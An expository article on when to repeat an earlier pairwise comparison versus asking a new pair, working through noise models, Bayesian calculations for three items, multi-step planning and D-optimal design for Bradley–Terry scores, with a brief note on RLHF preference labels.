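# Choosing the next pairwise comparison: when to repeat an earlier pair and when to ask a new one

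## The problem, the noise models and the goals

A pairwise comparison is a question that shows someone two items and asks which is better. For about a century, people have used such questions to rank things that have no natural measuring scale, such as handwriting, roast pork and the strength of chess players. One practical reason, given by Bradley (1982) in *Paired Comparisons*, is that tasters judge more easily when they have only a few samples in front of them. But the answers are sometimes wrong, and each one takes time or money to collect. Whoever collects them has to keep deciding which pair to ask about next.

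Suppose item A has beaten B, B has beaten C, and there is money for one more question. We could ask about A and C, which is a new pair, meaning one that nobody has compared yet, even if both items have appeared in other pairs. Or we could repeat A against B, in case the first answer was a mistake. A against C is the only comparison still missing, and a win for C would cast doubt on the whole order. But the two answers so far already suggest that A is better than C, and if the first answer was a mistake, the wrong item may be at the top of the list.

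### How answers go wrong

Whether to repeat a pair or ask a new one depends on how errors arise. The simplest assumption is the constant-error model, in which every answer is correct with the same probability p, whichever pair is compared. At p = 0.8, one answer in five is wrong on average for both A against B and A against C, even if A is only slightly better than B and much better than C. The model includes the order of the items but not the distances between them, which makes it convenient for proofs. Gu and Xu (2023), for example, use it in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, where errors are independent and the algorithm may repeat a pair any number of times.

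In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one item beats another depends on how far apart they are. Each item has a score, and the first item beats the second with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function of d, where d is the first item's score minus the second's. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.88. The odds multiply along the chain, so odds of 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C give 7.4 to 1 for A over C. Only score differences matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

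Under Bradley–Terry, wrong answers are most common on close pairs, where the order is hardest to find and a mistake often matters least. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer testing well. Where it failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The constant-error model describes human judgement more crudely, but it allows exact calculation by hand.

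In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model with normal instead of logistic noise in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Zermelo (1929) introduced the logistic formula in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928* that the leading researchers of the 1950s did not cite Zermelo's paper.

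In Thurstone's version, the noise arises because the impression an item makes on a person varies around a typical value each time they look at it. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest case, where impressions of all items vary equally and independently, an item whose typical value is one standard deviation higher than another's has a 76% chance of winning. The choice between normal and logistic noise rarely matters in practice, because the fitted models are usually very similar (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*).

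### What a second asking can teach

Both models describe a single answer. To value a repeat one also has to know how the second answer relates to the first.

Errors are fresh if they occur independently each time someone asks about a pair. Repeating the question then averages them out. If each answer is right with probability p = 0.8, the majority of five answers about one pair is right 94% of the time. Gu and Xu describe an efficient way to use such repeats. The odds that one item beats the other start even. Each answer in favour of that item multiplies the odds by p/(1−p), which is 4 when p is 0.8, and each answer against it divides them by the same factor. The questions stop once the odds are far enough from even. At p = 0.8, being 99% sure requires a lead of four answers, which takes fewer than seven questions on average.

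A persistent error recurs whenever the same pair is compared. Asking five times gives the same answer five times, and that answer is still right only 80% of the time. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study errors that are independent from pair to pair but fixed within each pair. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order of a long list, so they measure how far items land from their true positions. When errors are persistent, it is better to compare A with C, which can still teach something, than to repeat A against B, which cannot. Mistaking persistent errors for fresh ones wastes money on repeats and also creates false confidence, since three identical answers would raise the calculated confidence to 98% while the true figure stayed at 80%.

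Real judges may fall anywhere between these extremes, and it matters whether the same judge or a different one answers the repeat. Suppose a judge prefers the worse of two proofs after misreading a line. The same judge may well misread it again, whereas another might not. But if the worse proof has a confident tone that misleads nearly everyone, a second judge does not help much either. Thurstone started by observing that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, which is at least partly fresh error. Thurstone then extended the law from one observer judging many times to a group in which each member judges once. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone expected a slight majority for the better of two close items in both cases, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about features of the items. A later section reviews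 the evidence on how far human errors are fresh.

Judges can differ in taste, and "error" is then not quite the right word for their disagreement. Bradley described an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges each compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of its 10 with the other. Together, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which suggests that the roasts were of similar quality. More repeats from either judge would have given a more precise estimate of that judge's taste, but pooling the two judges hid a disagreement that more answers would not average away.

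### What counts as a good result

With a noise model in hand, the questioner can turn answers into probabilities. List every possible ranking, give each a starting probability, multiply it by the chance of the observed answers if that ranking were true, and rescale so that the total is one. This is Bayesian updating. In the opening case there are six rankings. If they start out equally likely, errors are fresh and p is 0.8, the two answers lead to this:

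| Ranking, best first | "A beats B" | "B beats C" | Chance of both answers | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | right | right | 0.64 | 48.5% |
| A, C, B | right | wrong | 0.16 | 12.1% |
| C, A, B | right | wrong | 0.16 | 12.1% |
| B, A, C | wrong | right | 0.16 | 12.1% |
| B, C, A | wrong | right | 0.16 | 12.1% |
| C, B, A | wrong | wrong | 0.04 | 3.0% |

How good this is depends on what the questioner wants. If the goal is to get the whole ranking exactly right, the chance of success is just under one half. A milder goal is to get as many pairs as possible in the right order, which makes swapping two neighbours a small error, far less serious than reversing the whole list. Here each of the three pairs is in the right order with probability 73%. That includes A and C, which nobody has compared, because the indirect evidence for that pair is exactly as strong as the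 table's evidence for the other two. If only the best item matters, the questioner picks A and is right with probability 61%.

The last goal is accurate scores. The table doesn't help here, because the constant-error model has no scores. Someone who wants to know how much better A is than B needs a model with scores, such as Bradley–Terry. They also need comparisons that someone looking only for the winner would skip.

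Other goals fall in between. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) deals with rankings that only have to be roughly right and with finding the top k items. It also distinguishes plans that fix all the pairs in advance from adaptive plans, which choose each pair based on earlier answers and can typically use fewer comparisons.

The best next question depends on the goal. If only the best item matters, repeating B against C in the example is a wasted question, because A remains the most likely winner whatever the answer, but the same repeat may be well worth asking if the goal is accurate scores. This principle applies to experimental design in general. In its Bayesian treatment, *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, defines the best design as the one with the highest expected utility, where the utility function reflects the purpose of the experiment.

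### Information gain and decision value

There are two common ways to measure the value of one more answer. The first uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is the sum of each ranking's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Six equally likely rankings have an entropy of 2.58 bits, and the probabilities in the table have an entropy of 2.14 bits. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy from its answer. Since the answer isn't known beforehand, the questioner calculates the new entropy for each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that answer is. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) describes a method that picks the candidate pair with the largest expected gain.

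The second number is the decision value, the expected improvement in the final choice. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines the medical equivalent as the expected utility of the best decision after seeing the new data, minus the expected utility of deciding now. The trial should stop once that difference falls below the cost of another patient.

Even with only two items, a comparison can have positive information gain but no decision value. Suppose A and B start level, p is 0.8 and errors are fresh. One answer in favour of A lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72. If the questioner repeats the pair, the second answer agrees with the first with probability 0.68, which raises A's chance of being better to 94%. With probability 0.32 it disagrees, and the two items are level again. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.54 bits, so the repeat has an information gain of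 0.18 bits. Its decision value is zero, because the questioner still picks A if the answers agree and can only guess if they disagree. Averaged over both outcomes, the final choice is right 80% of the time, the same as without the repeat. Two more answers instead of one would raise that figure to 90%, because a majority of three can overrule a wrong first answer.

*Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, by Frazier and Powell, shows that when choosing the best of several alternatives, the value of information can start near zero and rise with later measurements, instead of shrinking steadily. A rule that looks only one question ahead can therefore reject a pair that would have been worth asking about three times. The paper also shows that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly.

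Information gain avoids that trap in the two-item example, and it doesn't require anyone to state a goal or say how bad each mistake would be. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026) describes how awkward assigning such values can be, since the analyst has to express the benefit of a better inference and the cost of sampling in the same units. The paper also recounts a 1979 result that makes information gain and decision value less distinct. José Bernardo showed that, under mild conditions, information gain is itself a decision value for someone whose task is to report honest probabilities and whose reward depends only on the probability given to what turns out to be true. Someone who has to name a winner has a different task, and information about the order of the losers does not help with it.

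Some rules are meant to relate more closely to the final ranking. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) proposes asking about the pair whose answer is expected to make the most pairs of items swap places in the current order. This is still not quite decision value, since a wrong answer can change a ranking as much as a right one. In the opening case, under the constant-error model with fresh errors, the new pair and the repeat have the same information gain, but only the repeat improves the expected choice of best item, as the next section shows.

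### Reward models and the price of a label

The same choice arises, on a much larger scale, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI systems to behave as people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Human annotators see a prompt with two responses from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, often a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, to score responses in line with those labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two scores gives a predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response, and training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the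 predicted probability of that label is 73%. If it scores one point lower, the probability is only 27%, and training corrects the scores more strongly. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The labels are expensive because a person has to read and weigh both responses each time, and some prompts call for an expert. They are also noisy because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. A repeat means paying the same annotator or another one to judge the same two responses to the same prompt again, with money that could have bought a label on a new pair.

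## Three items: exact calculations of what a repeat is worth

With only three items, anyone can check by hand what a repeat is worth. The calculations below assume, as in the opening example, six equally likely rankings, fresh errors and a known p of 0.8. It makes no difference whether the same judge or another one answers a repeat. *Probabilistic Completion of a Knockout Tournament* (Hartigan, 1966) also starts from equally likely rankings, and estimates a full ranking from knockout results. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) studies the same kind of noisy answers for lists of any length. Research on sport has long used exact calculations for small contests, and *The efficacy of tournament designs* cites papers from 1959 to 1963 that derive each player's chance of finishing in each place.

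### After one answer

Suppose A has beaten B, and that is the only answer so far. We can calculate the information gain from the next question without working out six new probabilities for every possible answer. The next answer is uncertain because the questioner doesn't know the ranking and because the judge may make a mistake. Only the first kind of uncertainty contributes to information gain, so the gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy of the noise. Gu and Xu use this subtraction to prove how many questions noisy sorting needs. At p = 0.8, the noise accounts for 0.722 bits of the entropy of every answer.

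If the questioner repeats A against B, A wins again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The entropy of that answer is 0.904 bits, so the gain is 0.182 bits. For the new pair A against C, A is above C in two of the three rankings that put A above B, and in one of the three that put B above A. The chance that A is better than C is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and A wins the comparison with probability 0.56. The entropy of that answer is 0.990 bits, so the gain is 0.268 bits. The gain from B against C is the same, with C as the slight favourite.

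So far the calculation agrees with common sense about sport. *On Tournament Design* (2024) calls a rematch less informative than a new matchup because there is already some data on how the two teams compare.

If the goal is to name the best item, a new pair is again the better choice, but only comparing A with C helps. A is the best item with probability 53.3%. Comparing A with C raises the chance of naming the best item to 69.3%. Comparing B with C has the same information gain but leaves the chance at 53.3%, because A is still the most likely to be best if B wins, and A and C are equally likely to be best if C wins. Repeating A against B doesn't raise the chance either, for the same reason as in the two-item example. Sun and Dance (2012), in *When Majority Voting Fails*, had a similar intuition about picking the best of several answers from crowd workers. They expected methods that stop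 comparing poor performers to make fewer mistakes than a method that compares every pair equally often, for the same number of comparisons.

### After the chain

Now suppose B has also beaten C, as in the chain from the opening example. The first column of figures below again gives the chance of both answers under each ranking. The other columns multiply that chance by 0.8 if the third answer would be right under that ranking and by 0.2 if it would be wrong.

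| Ranking, best first | After the chain | A beats B again | B beats A | A beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.512 | 0.128 |
| A, C, B | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| B, A, C | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| B, C, A | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| C, A, B | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| C, B, A | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
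| Total | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Dividing a weight by its column total gives a probability. As the opening example showed, each of the three pairs is in the expected order with probability 0.727, including the one nobody has compared. Whichever pair comes next, the expected winner wins with probability 0.636 and the information gain is 0.224 bits. *Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) describes a ranking tool that is meant to show its user the comparison with the most entropy. Under the constant-error model, that rule could not choose among these three pairs, because their outcomes have equal entropy.

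The three questions differ in how much they help the questioner name the best item. Without another answer, the questioner names A and is right 60.6% of the time. Repeating A against B raises this to 67.9%. If A wins again, the two rankings with A first have a combined weight of 0.64, and the questioner names A. If B wins, the two rankings with B first have a combined weight of 0.256, against 0.16 for the two with A first, so the questioner switches to B. The chance of being right is therefore (0.64 + 0.256)/1.32.

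If the questioner asks about A and C instead, a win for A again leaves A's rankings with a weight of 0.64. A win for C leaves each item's two rankings with a weight of 0.16, so the questioner is equally likely to be right whether they stay with A or switch. The total chance of being right is (0.64 + 0.16)/1.32, or 60.6%, the same as before.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of news as the payoff of the best action after the news minus the payoff of the action one would have taken before it, both judged by the new beliefs. If the best action changes at a belief of 0.5, news that moves a belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a lot, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because the action stays the same. In the chain, the gain from the repeat comes from the chance that B wins it. B is then best with probability 53.3% and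 A with 33.3%, so switching to B gains 20 percentage points. This happens 36.4% of the time, for an expected gain of 7.3 points. A win for C over A also lowers A's chance of being best from 60.6% to 33.3%, but it is worth nothing because no other item becomes a better choice.

Counting only the information about which item is best solves part of the problem. Repeating A against B then gives 0.196 bits, asking A against C gives 0.156, and repeating B against C gives 0.113. This breaks the tie in favour of the right question, A against B. But A against C still gives quite a lot of information about the best item without improving the choice at all, because learning how confident to be in that choice also counts as information.

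The other goals give different results again:

| Next question | Information gain | Best item named | Pairs in the right order, of 3 | Whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.6% | 2.18 | 48.5% |
| Repeat A–B | 0.224 bits | 67.9% | 2.25 | 48.5% |
| Repeat B–C | 0.224 bits | 60.6% | 2.25 | 48.5% |
| New pair A–C | 0.224 bits | 60.6% | 2.18 | 48.5% |

Either repeat slightly increases the expected number of correctly ordered pairs. No single question improves the chance of getting the whole ranking right, because the ranking A, B, C starts out so much more probable than the others that one contrary answer can at most make others equally probable. When the goal is accurate scores, the value of a question is measured by Fisher information, which is how precisely an answer lets us estimate the scores.

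These results also hold for other values of p. Under the constant-error model, the three pairs tie on information gain after the chain for any p between 0.5 and 1, and repeating A against B raises the chance of naming the best item by p(1−p)(2p−1) / (1 + 2p(1−p)). This gain is 3.2 percentage points at p = 0.6, 7.3 at p = 0.8 and 6.1 at p = 0.9. It is largest around p = 0.8, because a repeat adds little information when answers are very noisy and there is rarely a mistake to correct when they are very reliable.

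### Why the missing comparison does not improve the choice

Symmetry also gives the result for A against C without arithmetic. Suppose C beats A. Then A has beaten B, B has beaten C and C has beaten A. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves this list of answers unchanged, so the questioner must believe the same about all three items. Each is therefore best with probability one third, and naming A is as good as naming B or C. If A beats C instead, A is further ahead than before. Naming A is a best choice after either answer, so the questioner may as well name A without asking.

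The same argument applies to the other two ranking goals. Renaming the items turns the order A, B, C into B, C, A and then into C, A, B, so these three orders are equally good after a cycle. Each is four times as likely as any of the other three orders, and the questioner has no reason to give up A, B, C.

The argument relies on the prior, the errors and the goal being symmetric across the items. It fails if the questioner has reason to favour C from the start. Suppose that before any comparison C has a 50% chance of being best and A and B have 25% each, with both orders of the other two items equally likely. After the chain, A is the favourite at 52.6%. Comparing A with C raises the chance of naming the best item to 63.2%, while repeating A against B raises it only to 58.9%. If C wins, the answers form a cycle as before, but the prior breaks the tie in C's favour. This could easily matter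 in practice, for example if C comes from a source that has usually produced the best items.

The goal matters in the same way. If the questioner only wants to know whether A is better than C, asking directly raises the chance of a correct verdict from 72.7% to 80%, while repeating A against B leaves it unchanged. Neither question is better for every purpose. Under David Blackwell's theorem, as given in *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026), one source of information is at least as valuable as another in every decision exactly when someone could imitate the second source by scrambling the signals of the first. Wang's example has three possible states and two sources, one of which shows whether the first state is true and the other whether the third is. The better source depends on which state one needs to identify.

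The questioner might also be allowed not to name a winner. Suppose a correct name earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero. After the chain, naming A scores 0.21 points on average. Asking about A and C first raises the average to 0.33, because the questioner can decline if C wins. Repeating A against B raises it to 0.36, so the repeat is still better, but by much less than before.

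With persistent errors, A against C is the only remaining question that can add information. By the symmetry argument, its answer doesn't improve the choice, so no further question can raise the 60.6%. The questioner only learns how far to trust the choice, since A's chance rises to 76.2% if A wins and falls to 33.3% if C wins.

### The fork, where the new pair wins

A small change in the earlier answers reverses the advice. Suppose A has beaten B and C has beaten B. A and C are then each best with probability 47.6%, and B with probability under 5%. Asking about A and C raises the chance of naming the best item to 76.2%. Repeating A against B raises it only to 53.3%, because the main effect that answer can have is to make the questioner doubt A and name C instead. The new pair also has the higher information gain, 0.278 bits compared with 0.141 for the repeat.

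The chain and the fork each contain one answer about each of the same two pairs, and neither includes a comparison of A with C. In the chain, the earlier answers already suggest how that comparison would turn out, and A leads whatever the result. In the fork, A and C are the two leading items, and the earlier answers give no indication of which would win. A questioner who counts only how often each pair has been compared would treat the two cases alike.

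If A has beaten both B and C, information gain is a misleading guide for someone who wants to find the best item. The most informative question is B against C, at 0.278 bits, because the earlier answers leave that pair completely open, but it only compares the two losers. A is best with probability 76.2%. With two questions left, asking B against C first keeps the chance of picking the best item at 76.2%, whatever the second question is. Repeating one of A's wins first can raise that chance to 80.8%.

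### When distant items are easier to compare

Now suppose that errors are rarer between items further apart in the true ranking. Judges compare neighbours correctly with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds for two steps gives 16 to 1, so judges compare items two places apart correctly with probability 0.941. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probabilities for three items whose scores are spaced 1.39 apart.

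After a single answer, a new pair is still more informative than a repeat, at 0.372 bits against 0.223. After the chain, the tie is gone and the repeat is also ahead on information, at 0.271 bits against 0.228 for comparing A with C. An answer about A and C is likely to be more reliable than a repeat of A and B, which reduces the noise from 0.640 bits to 0.486. But it is also easier to predict, because the questioner already expects A to beat C with probability 80.4%, compared with 67.4% for A to beat B again. This predictability lowers the information by more than the added reliability raises it.

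The repeat also remains the better choice for naming the best item. It raises the chance of naming it correctly from 72.0% to 76.8%, while comparing A with C leaves it at 72.0%. The symmetry argument still applies, because these errors depend on an item's place in the ranking and not on which item it is. A win for C now cancels the first two answers completely and makes all six rankings equally likely again, which is a larger effect than under constant errors.

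The remark about rematches in *On Tournament Design* therefore holds after one result, but not in general. There can be as much evidence about a pair that has never met as about one that has. If distant items are easier to tell apart, a rematch between close neighbours can also be more informative than a first game between distant items.

### Planning more than one question ahead

Except in the case where A had beaten both rivals, all the comparisons of decision value so far assume that the next question is the last. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, call a rule myopic if it always picks the observation that most reduces uncertainty about the relevant quantity in the current round. In their setting, where all uncertainty is normally distributed, this is the right rule when only one round remains. With more rounds to come, it can miss observations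 that are only slightly informative individually but highly informative in combination.

Suppose two questions remain after the chain, and the goal is to name the best item. The questioner repeats A against B. If A wins again, no single further answer would change the choice. If B wins, A and B have one win each, and the questioner compares them a third time. This plan names the best item with probability 73.7%. Starting with A against C gives at most 67.9%, which a single repeat of A against B achieves without a second question. *On Tournament Design* objects that a rematch leaves a disappointing uncertainty if each team wins once and there is no third game, but two questions leave room for that game.

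Repeating B against C as the last question doesn't help to name the best item, because neither answer changes the choice. As the first of two questions, the repeat also leads to 73.7%, exactly as good as starting with A against B, because its answer shows which question to ask next. If B beats C again, B is a more serious rival to A, and the questioner compares A with B. If C wins, the two answers about B and C cancel out, C is effectively untested, and the questioner compares A with C.

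The same thing happens one step earlier, when A has beaten B and two questions remain. B against C would have no decision value as the last question, but asking it first gives a 72.5% chance of naming the best item, the same as asking A against C first. Repeating A against B first gives 69.3%. A questioner who calculates decision value only one question ahead would therefore rule out one of the two best choices. That does no harm here, because the calculation recommends the other, A against C.

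One-step calculation gives no guidance for the whole ranking, because after the chain any one question on its own has a decision value of zero. Two questions together raise the chance of getting the whole ranking right from 48.5% to 54.3%, whichever pair comes first. A questioner who stops as soon as the next answer isn't worth the effort of asking would stop here, even if asking took almost no effort. Frazier and Powell describe this pattern and show that it ends once each alternative has enough measurements, after which further ones bring steadily smaller improvements. The pattern also occurs outside rankings. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* revisits a 1984 result in economics, which showed that under certain conditions each additional amount of information is worth more than the last over some range.

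One remedy is to value a block of repeats together. Priekule and Meisel (2017), in *A Bayesian Ranking and Selection Problem with Pairwise Comparisons*, started with a rule that picks the pair with the highest one-step decision value. They found that this value soon falls to zero for every pair as answers accumulate, at which point their rule picks at random. Their second rule calculates the expected improvement from asking about a pair once, twice, three times and so on up to the remaining budget, divides each by the number of questions, and picks the pair with the best ratio. For the whole ranking after the chain, asking about A and B twice would score 2.9 percentage points per question, where the one-step rule gives zero. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 items, the second rule outperformed the one-step rule, random pairs and a knockout tournament. However, the simulations used a model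 in which every pair has its own win probability, so A beating B and B beating C is no evidence about A against C. The chain example depends on that indirect evidence. The rule also evaluates only repeats of one pair, so it would miss a plan that starts with B against C and then moves on to A.

Mixed plans can matter a lot. Liang and colleagues give an example with three sources of information about a single number. The first gives a weak reading of the number, the second gives a strong reading plus an unknown bias, and the third gives a strong reading minus the same bias. If the bias could be large, neither strong source is much use alone, but together they cancel it out. A myopic questioner consults the weak source forever, whereas a patient one eventually uses only the other two.

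Liang and colleagues also prove that myopic choice is often good enough. It is optimal from the start if the questioner chooses observations in large enough blocks, or if observing one source never changes the relative value of the others. In almost all other cases, provided that no source is redundant, the optimal plan becomes myopic after a finite number of rounds, because the sources come to look nearly independent as evidence accumulates. These proofs assume normally distributed readings, for which the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the values of the readings. With pairwise comparisons, it does depend on the answers. After the chain, a win for A over C leaves the questioner in a very different position from a win for C over A. Liang and colleagues expect the result about later rounds to extend beyond normal readings for some kinds of decision, but they don't expect myopic choice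 to be optimal from the start, which is what matters with three items and only a handful of questions.

The results are less reassuring for noisy tests with a few possible outcomes, which are closer to pairwise comparisons. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that choosing greedily by information gain or by decision value can perform poorly there, because tests can be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. One of its examples, which resembles the tie after the chain, has n equally likely hypotheses and one test to check each, but only the truth of the last hypothesis matters. Testing that hypothesis would settle the question, but a rule that tries to eliminate as much probability as possible rates all the tests equally and may need n/2 of them on average. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated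 and Noisy Tests* (2016) adds that when noise makes certainty impossible, a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly if tests complement each other.

Golovin and colleagues propose a different greedy rule. It links every two hypotheses that call for different decisions, weights each link by the product of their probabilities, and chooses the test expected to cut the most weight. If the decision is which item to name as best, this rule also picks the right question after the chain, a repeat of A against B. That would cut 76.8% of the weight, compared with 76.4% for A against C and 72.2% for a repeat of B against C. The narrow margin between the first two is a little worrying, since they differ so much in decision value. The rule's guarantee applies to cases where the tests can eventually settle the decision for certain, which no finite number of noisy comparisons can do.

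An alternative is to plan all the remaining questions exactly, but this is practical only for very small problems. With three items and two questions, there are 36 possible sequences of pairs and answers. With ten items, there are 45 pairs and more than 3.6 million rankings, and planning five questions ahead requires considering almost six billion sequences.

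## Optimal design theory: how to divide a budget among pairs

In the three-item case, the goal was to name the best item or find the order, with only one or two questions left. Someone who wants accurate Bradley–Terry scores usually has a larger budget, perhaps a few hundred answers, and may divide it among the pairs in any proportion. Optimal design theory is used to find the best proportions. The questioner repeats a pair with a large share many times and never asks a pair with a share of zero. The theory assumes fresh errors and one set of scores, whether the same judge or another one answers the repeats. If errors were persistent, giving a pair a large share would waste answers.

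### How answers add up

Suppose A beats B with probability q. If A wins, a small increase in A's score would raise the log-probability of that answer at rate 1 − q. If B wins, the same increase would lower it at rate q. The Fisher information from one answer is the average square of these rates, q(1−q)² + (1−q)q², which simplifies to q(1−q), or λ for short. This information falls as the answer becomes more predictable, from 0.25 for evenly matched items to 0.16 if the favourite wins 80% of the time and less than 0.05 if it wins 95% of the time.

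For several items, the information is a matrix with one row and one column per item. Each answer about A and B adds λAB to both items' diagonal entries and subtracts it from the two entries where one item's row meets the other's column. The matrix for the whole experiment is the sum over all answers. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, point out that this matrix is a graph Laplacian, a kind of matrix used to study networks. Only score differences matter, so with three items we can fix C's score at zero and delete its row and column. The remaining rows are (a + b, −a) and (−a, a + c), where a is the number of A–B answers times λAB, and b and c are the same products for A–C and B–C.

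With plenty of answers, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated scores. To compare designs, we reduce the matrix to a single number, usually its determinant. A D-optimal design maximises this determinant, which minimises the volume of the region of uncertainty around the estimated scores. This region is the counterpart, for several scores, of the error bar around a single estimate.

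For three items the determinant is (a + b)(a + c) − a² = ab + ac + bc. Each product corresponds to one way of connecting the three items with two pairs. A theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff extends this to any number of items. Each set of pairs that connects all the items without a loop contributes the product of the information on its pairs, and the determinant is the sum of these products.

### Three items and the 74% threshold

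Suppose the questioner has spent equally on A–B and B–C and nothing on A–C. Take the amount spent on each as one unit, which might be one answer or a hundred. The determinant is λAB × λBC. A second unit on A–B doubles it. A unit on A–C multiplies it by 1 + λAC(1/λAB + 1/λBC). The repeat is therefore at least as good as the new pair when

λAC(1/λAB + 1/λBC) ≤ 1.

The variance of a difference estimated from one unit of direct answers is proportional to 1/λ, and variances add along a chain. The current variance of the estimated gap between A and C is therefore proportional to 1/λAB + 1/λBC, while a direct estimate alone would have variance proportional to 1/λAC. Repeating an earlier pair is at least as good as comparing A and C directly when the direct estimate would be no more precise than the existing indirect one.

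If the gap d between A and B equals the gap between B and C, the condition is that λAC is at most half of λAB. For a gap of d, λ is 1/(2 + 2 cosh d), where cosh d, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of e^d and e^(−d). The condition becomes 1 + cosh 2d ≥ 2 + 2 cosh d, which simplifies to cosh² d ≥ 1 + cosh d because 1 + cosh 2d equals 2 cosh² d. The two sides are equal when cosh d is the golden ratio, about 1.618, whose square is one more than itself. The threshold is therefore a gap of about 1.06, or about 184 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. At that gap, A beats B 74% of the time and A beats C 89% of the time.

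The same threshold applies when dividing a whole budget. Let r be λAC/λAB. The best share for the outer pair is (2r − 1)/(4r − 1) if r is above one half, and zero otherwise.

| Gap between neighbours | A beats B | A beats C | Determinant after a repeat | Determinant after asking A–C | Best share for A–C | Efficiency of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | ×2 | ×3.00 | 33% | 100% |
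| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | ×2 | ×2.67 | 29% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | ×2 | ×2.07 | 6% | 95.7% |
| 1.06 | 74% | 89% | ×2 | ×2.00 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 94% | ×2 | ×1.69 | 0% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | ×2 | ×1.34 | 0% | 77.1% |

Efficiency here is the number of answers the best design would need to reach a given determinant, divided by the number the design in question needs. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many answers as the best design.

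The scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the opening section fall just below the threshold, so the new pair is slightly better there. But it gets only 6% of the budget, and leaving it out would reduce efficiency by just 0.2%. Beyond the threshold, the best design leaves out the outer pair, however large the budget.

When the gaps differ, the best design can leave out the outer pair even if only one of the neighbouring pairs is lopsided. If the gaps are d and e, the outer pair gets no comparisons once cosh(d + e) reaches 1 + cosh d + cosh e. Gaps of 0.5 and 2 meet this condition, although A beats B only 62% of the time. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, studied the three-item case and found that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the scores, so different scores can call for different pairs as well as different shares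 for the same pairs.

### Longer lists and the path theorem

*Geometry of Optimal Design* (Röttger, 2020) illustrates the four-item case with a chess grandmaster, a professional, a regular player and a beginner. If all four were equally strong, the most informative tournament would divide the games equally among the six pairs. As their strengths move apart, the best tournament uses five pairs, then four or three. Three is the minimum because fewer pairs would leave some players unconnected to the rest. For the players in the example, a game between the grandmaster and the beginner would reveal almost nothing, and only neighbours in strength should meet: grandmaster against professional, professional against regular player, and regular player against beginner.

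This pattern is general. *The semialgebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2021) proves that every D-optimal design with the fewest possible pairs is a path, in which each item has at most two partners. This follows from the three-item condition by a short argument.

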